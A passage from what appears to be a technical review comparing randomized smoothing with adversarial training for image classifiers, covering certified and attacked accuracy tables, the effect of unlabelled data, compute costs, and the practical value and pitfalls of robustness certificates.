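| MeanSparse | – | at most 87.3% | Large modified network | Generated images |

The first two rows are for single networks at $\sigma=0.25$. Better training raises both certified figures. The ETH Zurich researchers reached 50.0% with noise training alone, and Salman and colleagues' best SmoothAdv network reached 58%, or 63% with unlabelled images.

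The closest figures for the clean accuracy of adversarial training come from networks trained against the L-infinity limit of 8/255. The networks from Wu and colleagues and from MeanSparse correctly label 95.8% and 93.6% of clean images, respectively. An L2 limit of 0.5 is a weaker threat, so training against it should reduce clean accuracy no more than this. By that estimate, the best adversarially trained networks are a few percentage points more accurate on clean images than the best smoothed classifier.

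Without extra data, the best smoothed classifier in the table certifies 63.8% of images, and the adversarially trained ResNet-18 has an attacked accuracy of 71.6%. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, which could easily account for the gap of about eight points, so these results do not show which classifier is more robust. The smoothed system is also much larger than the ResNet-18.

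The adversarial training records are about 22 points above the best certified figure. To reverse the ranking, stronger attacks would have to lower the records by more than that, and they have usually lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by much less. For example, using twenty steps of PGD instead of seven lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about four points. The record networks are therefore probably more robust than the smoothed classifiers at this radius, though nobody has proved it. Some of their lead may come from the generated images, since none of the smoothing methods in the table trained the classifier on such images.

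### ImageNet

The ImageNet results compare smoothing methods only with one another. With the same ResNet-50 architecture and data, SmoothAdv has certified accuracy seven percentage points higher than noise training at an L2 radius of 0.5, but its clean accuracy is two points lower. The systems with diffusion denoisers have much higher certified accuracy at that radius, but they use far larger networks.

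The ImageNet leaderboard for adversarial training uses an L-infinity limit of 4/255, so its results do not fit this comparison. Smoothing would have to certify an L2 radius of 6.09 to cover that limit, but with 100,000 noisy copies and $\sigma=1.0$ it cannot certify a radius above 3.8. Reaching 6.09 would require a $\sigma$ of at least 1.6. Salman and colleagues converted their ImageNet results only to a limit of 1/255. At that limit, SmoothAdv had a certified accuracy of 38.2% and a clean accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 28.6% and 57.2% for noise training.

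### The same extra images for both methods

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) came closer to a matched comparison in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained an adversarial variant and a noise-based variant with the same Wide-ResNet design, CIFAR-10 images and 500,000 unlabelled images.

The researchers took the unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. A classifier picked the 50,000 images that looked most like each CIFAR-10 class, and the researchers removed any close to a test image. An ordinary network then labelled the images, and each variant trained on the real and predicted labels together.

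The two variants differ only in the penalty they add to the cross-entropy loss on clean images:

$$\text{adversarial: } \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x),F(x')\big), \qquad \text{noise-based: } \mathbb{E}_z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x),F(x+z)\big).$$

The first penalises the largest change in the network's output that PGD can find, while the second penalises the average change under Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.25$. Carmon and colleagues then smoothed the network trained with the second penalty and certified it using 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

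| Variant | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (TRADES, published earlier) | None | 84.9% | at most 55.4% at 8/255 |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 89.7% | at most 62.5% at 8/255 |
| Noise-based | None | 77.9% | at least 58.6% at 2/255 |
| Noise-based | 500,000 | 80.7% | at least 63.8% at 2/255 |

The final robust accuracies are almost equal, but the adversarial variant's was measured at an L-infinity limit four times as large. The 62.5% is also an upper bound, and RobustBench lists the same network at 59.5% under AutoAttack.

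The clean accuracies are directly comparable, and the noise-based variant's is nine points lower. The choice of noise level and training loss may explain part of that difference. Salman and colleagues' network with 68.2% certified accuracy at 2/255 also had 86.2% clean accuracy, so smoothing can do better on both measures.

Both variants gained from the extra images. Accuracy under attack rose by about seven points, which Carmon and colleagues attribute directly to the images, and certified accuracy rose by about five. When they replaced some of the selected images with random ones, the noise-based variant's performance fell more, but both variants still improved when only half of the images were relevant.

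Most of the gain came from the extra images rather than their labels. On SVHN, at a limit of 4/255, adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised the adversarial variant's accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% when the true labels were used. Carmon and colleagues also prove that unlabelled examples can supply most of the extra data that robust learning needs in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples guesses the other labels well enough that averaging over many examples cancels the noise and leaves the direction that separates the classes.

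### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

The comparison between smoothing and adversarial training is fairer when smoothed classifiers are attacked too. Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 steps of their SmoothAdv attack. With one noise sample per step, the attack was weaker than an ordinary PGD attack on the base classifier, but it grew stronger with more samples, up to about 128.

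The attacked accuracies fell below the certified accuracies of the best SmoothAdv networks, so the best noise-trained classifier's robust accuracy at radius 0.5 must lie between 43% and 58%. Measured accuracy under attack also depends on how many noisy copies the defender uses, because abstentions count as errors and more copies mean fewer abstentions.

Salman and colleagues also smoothed networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. These had lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv networks at every radius, so resistance to PGD is not enough to make a network a good base classifier.

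*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares adversarially trained and smoothed classifiers under the same attacks on four medical image datasets. The table gives results for adversarial training and Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS), a variant of smoothing, under a 20-step version of AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

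| Dataset | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, ARS | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (NIH-CXR) | 89.1% | 84.8% | 74.2% | 72.8% |
| Tissue slides (NCT-CRC-HE-100K) | 92.2% | 86.8% | 76.3% | 74.6% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 75.2% | 69.8% | 54.2% | 52.7% |
| Retinas (EyePACS) | 78.2% | 72.9% | 58.3% | 57.6% |

Adversarial training scores four to five points higher than ARS on clean images but less than two points higher under attack. The scores under attack have standard deviations of about three to four points across five runs, so the lead under attack could be due to chance. Attacks on randomised classifiers can be too weak unless they average over the noise, which would make ARS look more robust than it is.

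Dhar and colleagues also report certified accuracies, but these are less reliable. Their method, HyCAS, builds a network from blocks that can each at most double the distance between two inputs. These effects multiply, so ten blocks could increase the distance 1,024 times, but the paper concludes that a whole stack of blocks can at most double it. A certificate based on that factor of two could be far too large. They report that HyCAS certifies 8.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0 with $\sigma=0.25$, although the standard smoothing certificate cannot exceed 0.95 with 100,000 copies.

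Their ImageNet baseline also appears to be wrong. They list plain smoothing at $\sigma=0.25$ with 48.7% at radius 0.25 and zero at 0.5, whereas Salman and colleagues give 49% at radius 0.5. They seem to have put the results for radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 in the columns for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which makes plain smoothing look much worse than it is.

### Generalisation gaps

The measurements of generalisation gaps come from separate studies with different networks and training settings.

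| Gap | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Shrinks as the noise level rises, on four datasets (Gao and colleagues) | 26.3 points on CIFAR-10, against 10.5 for ordinary training (Xiao and colleagues) |
| Attacked | No published measurement found | 58.9 points on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255 (Xiao and colleagues) |
| Certified | No published measurement found | No certificate to measure |

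Noise training therefore shrinks the clean gap, while adversarial training widened it in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues.

Adversarial training produces a large gap between training and test accuracy under attack, but no one has measured the corresponding gap for noise training. Even Carmon and colleagues, who trained models both ways on the same images, report only test accuracy.

The adversarial gaps in the table come from networks trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they might be much smaller with the millions of generated images that recent work uses. A matched experiment would train one network design with smoothing and with adversarial training on the same images, then measure clean and attacked accuracy on the training and test sets. It would also certify the smoothed network's predictions on a sample of each set.

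### Training and prediction costs

Adversarial training takes more computation than smoothing during training, but less for each prediction. The table lists the number of gradient computations for one image in one pass through the training data, and the number of network runs after training.

| Method | Gradients per training image | Runs per prediction | Runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 1 | 100 or more | 100,100 |
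| SmoothAdv, heaviest CIFAR-10 setting | 88 | 100 or more | 100,100 |
| SmoothAdv, ImageNet setting | 2 or 3 | 100 or more | 100,100 |
| PGD training, seven steps | 8 | 1 | No certificate |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row covers deterministic certified networks such as the one from Lai and colleagues. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that these networks get a certificate from the difference between the two highest class scores, which a single run provides. Training them takes more computation than the table suggests, because most designs recalculate constrained weights at every step.

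Smoothing makes prediction much slower. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, labelling a million images with 100 noisy copies each would take about 42 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 25 minutes for a single run per image. Certifying them all at 110 seconds each would take about three and a half years. With a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier, every noisy copy has to go through two networks.

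Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that these runs are independent, so a user can divide them among many graphics cards, each of which only needs enough memory to hold the network. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. They add that researchers rarely compare the computing resources that different kinds of certificate require, although users need such comparisons to choose between them.

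The highest accuracies under attack require far more training than the table indicates. According to Brau and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network that reached 74% used more than $10^{21}$ operations. Someone who downloads that network skips the training and needs only one run per prediction. Smoothing can also reuse other people's training, through pretrained denoisers and classifiers, but each prediction still takes many runs.

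### What a certificate is worth in practice

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a cat until the classifier labels it "dog". If the altered image lies well inside the dog region, the classifier can certify that wrong label too. They conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image.

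That conclusion is too strong if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most $\varepsilon$, and the image that arrives has a certified radius $R$ larger than $\varepsilon$. The original image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the one that arrived, so it must get the same prediction, and any attack did not change the answer. If the operator accepts only predictions with $R>\varepsilon$, every wrong answer accepted would also have been wrong without the attack, apart from rare sampling errors.

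This rule rejects many ordinary images. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the best smoothed classifier in the earlier table would accept and correctly label 65.5% of unaltered images. An attacker could cause more rejections, because a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can reduce the certified radius by up to $\varepsilon$. Only images with an original radius above $2\varepsilon$, or 1.0 here, are guaranteed to pass after an attack, and the best CIFAR-10 systems certify only about 40% of images at that radius. The rule therefore suits tasks where a person can check the rejected images.

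The argument also depends on choosing the right norm and limit. Cullen and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat a certificate by using a different norm, or by rotating or shifting the image, which can produce a large L2 change that people barely notice. This is a serious limitation, but adversarial training also targets a chosen set of perturbations and provides no proof even for those.

Certificates can also help an attacker. The guarantee still holds when the radius is published, but an attacker who knows that no successful perturbation lies within it can start the search further out. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Hiding the radius may slow an outside attacker, but anyone who has the network can calculate it.

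Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that some protection is better than none, and answer that words such as "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other security measures. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by comparison with differential privacy, where companies can advertise a formal guarantee, and not with a study of people using certified classifiers. Stating the norm, the radius and the chance of error next to every certificate would make misunderstanding less likely. Cullen and colleagues also want developers to explain what a radius means for a particular dataset, since a radius of 2 could be large or small depending on how far apart the images are.

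Errors in a program can make its certificates wrong even when the underlying theorem is correct. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers found errors in a published certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. One common source of such errors is stopping too early when a method approaches a layer's maximum stretch from below, which underestimates the stretch and makes the certified radius too large. Attacking a sample of certified images takes little compute and can reveal these mistakes, because a deterministic certificate is wrong if even one attack succeeds inside its radius.
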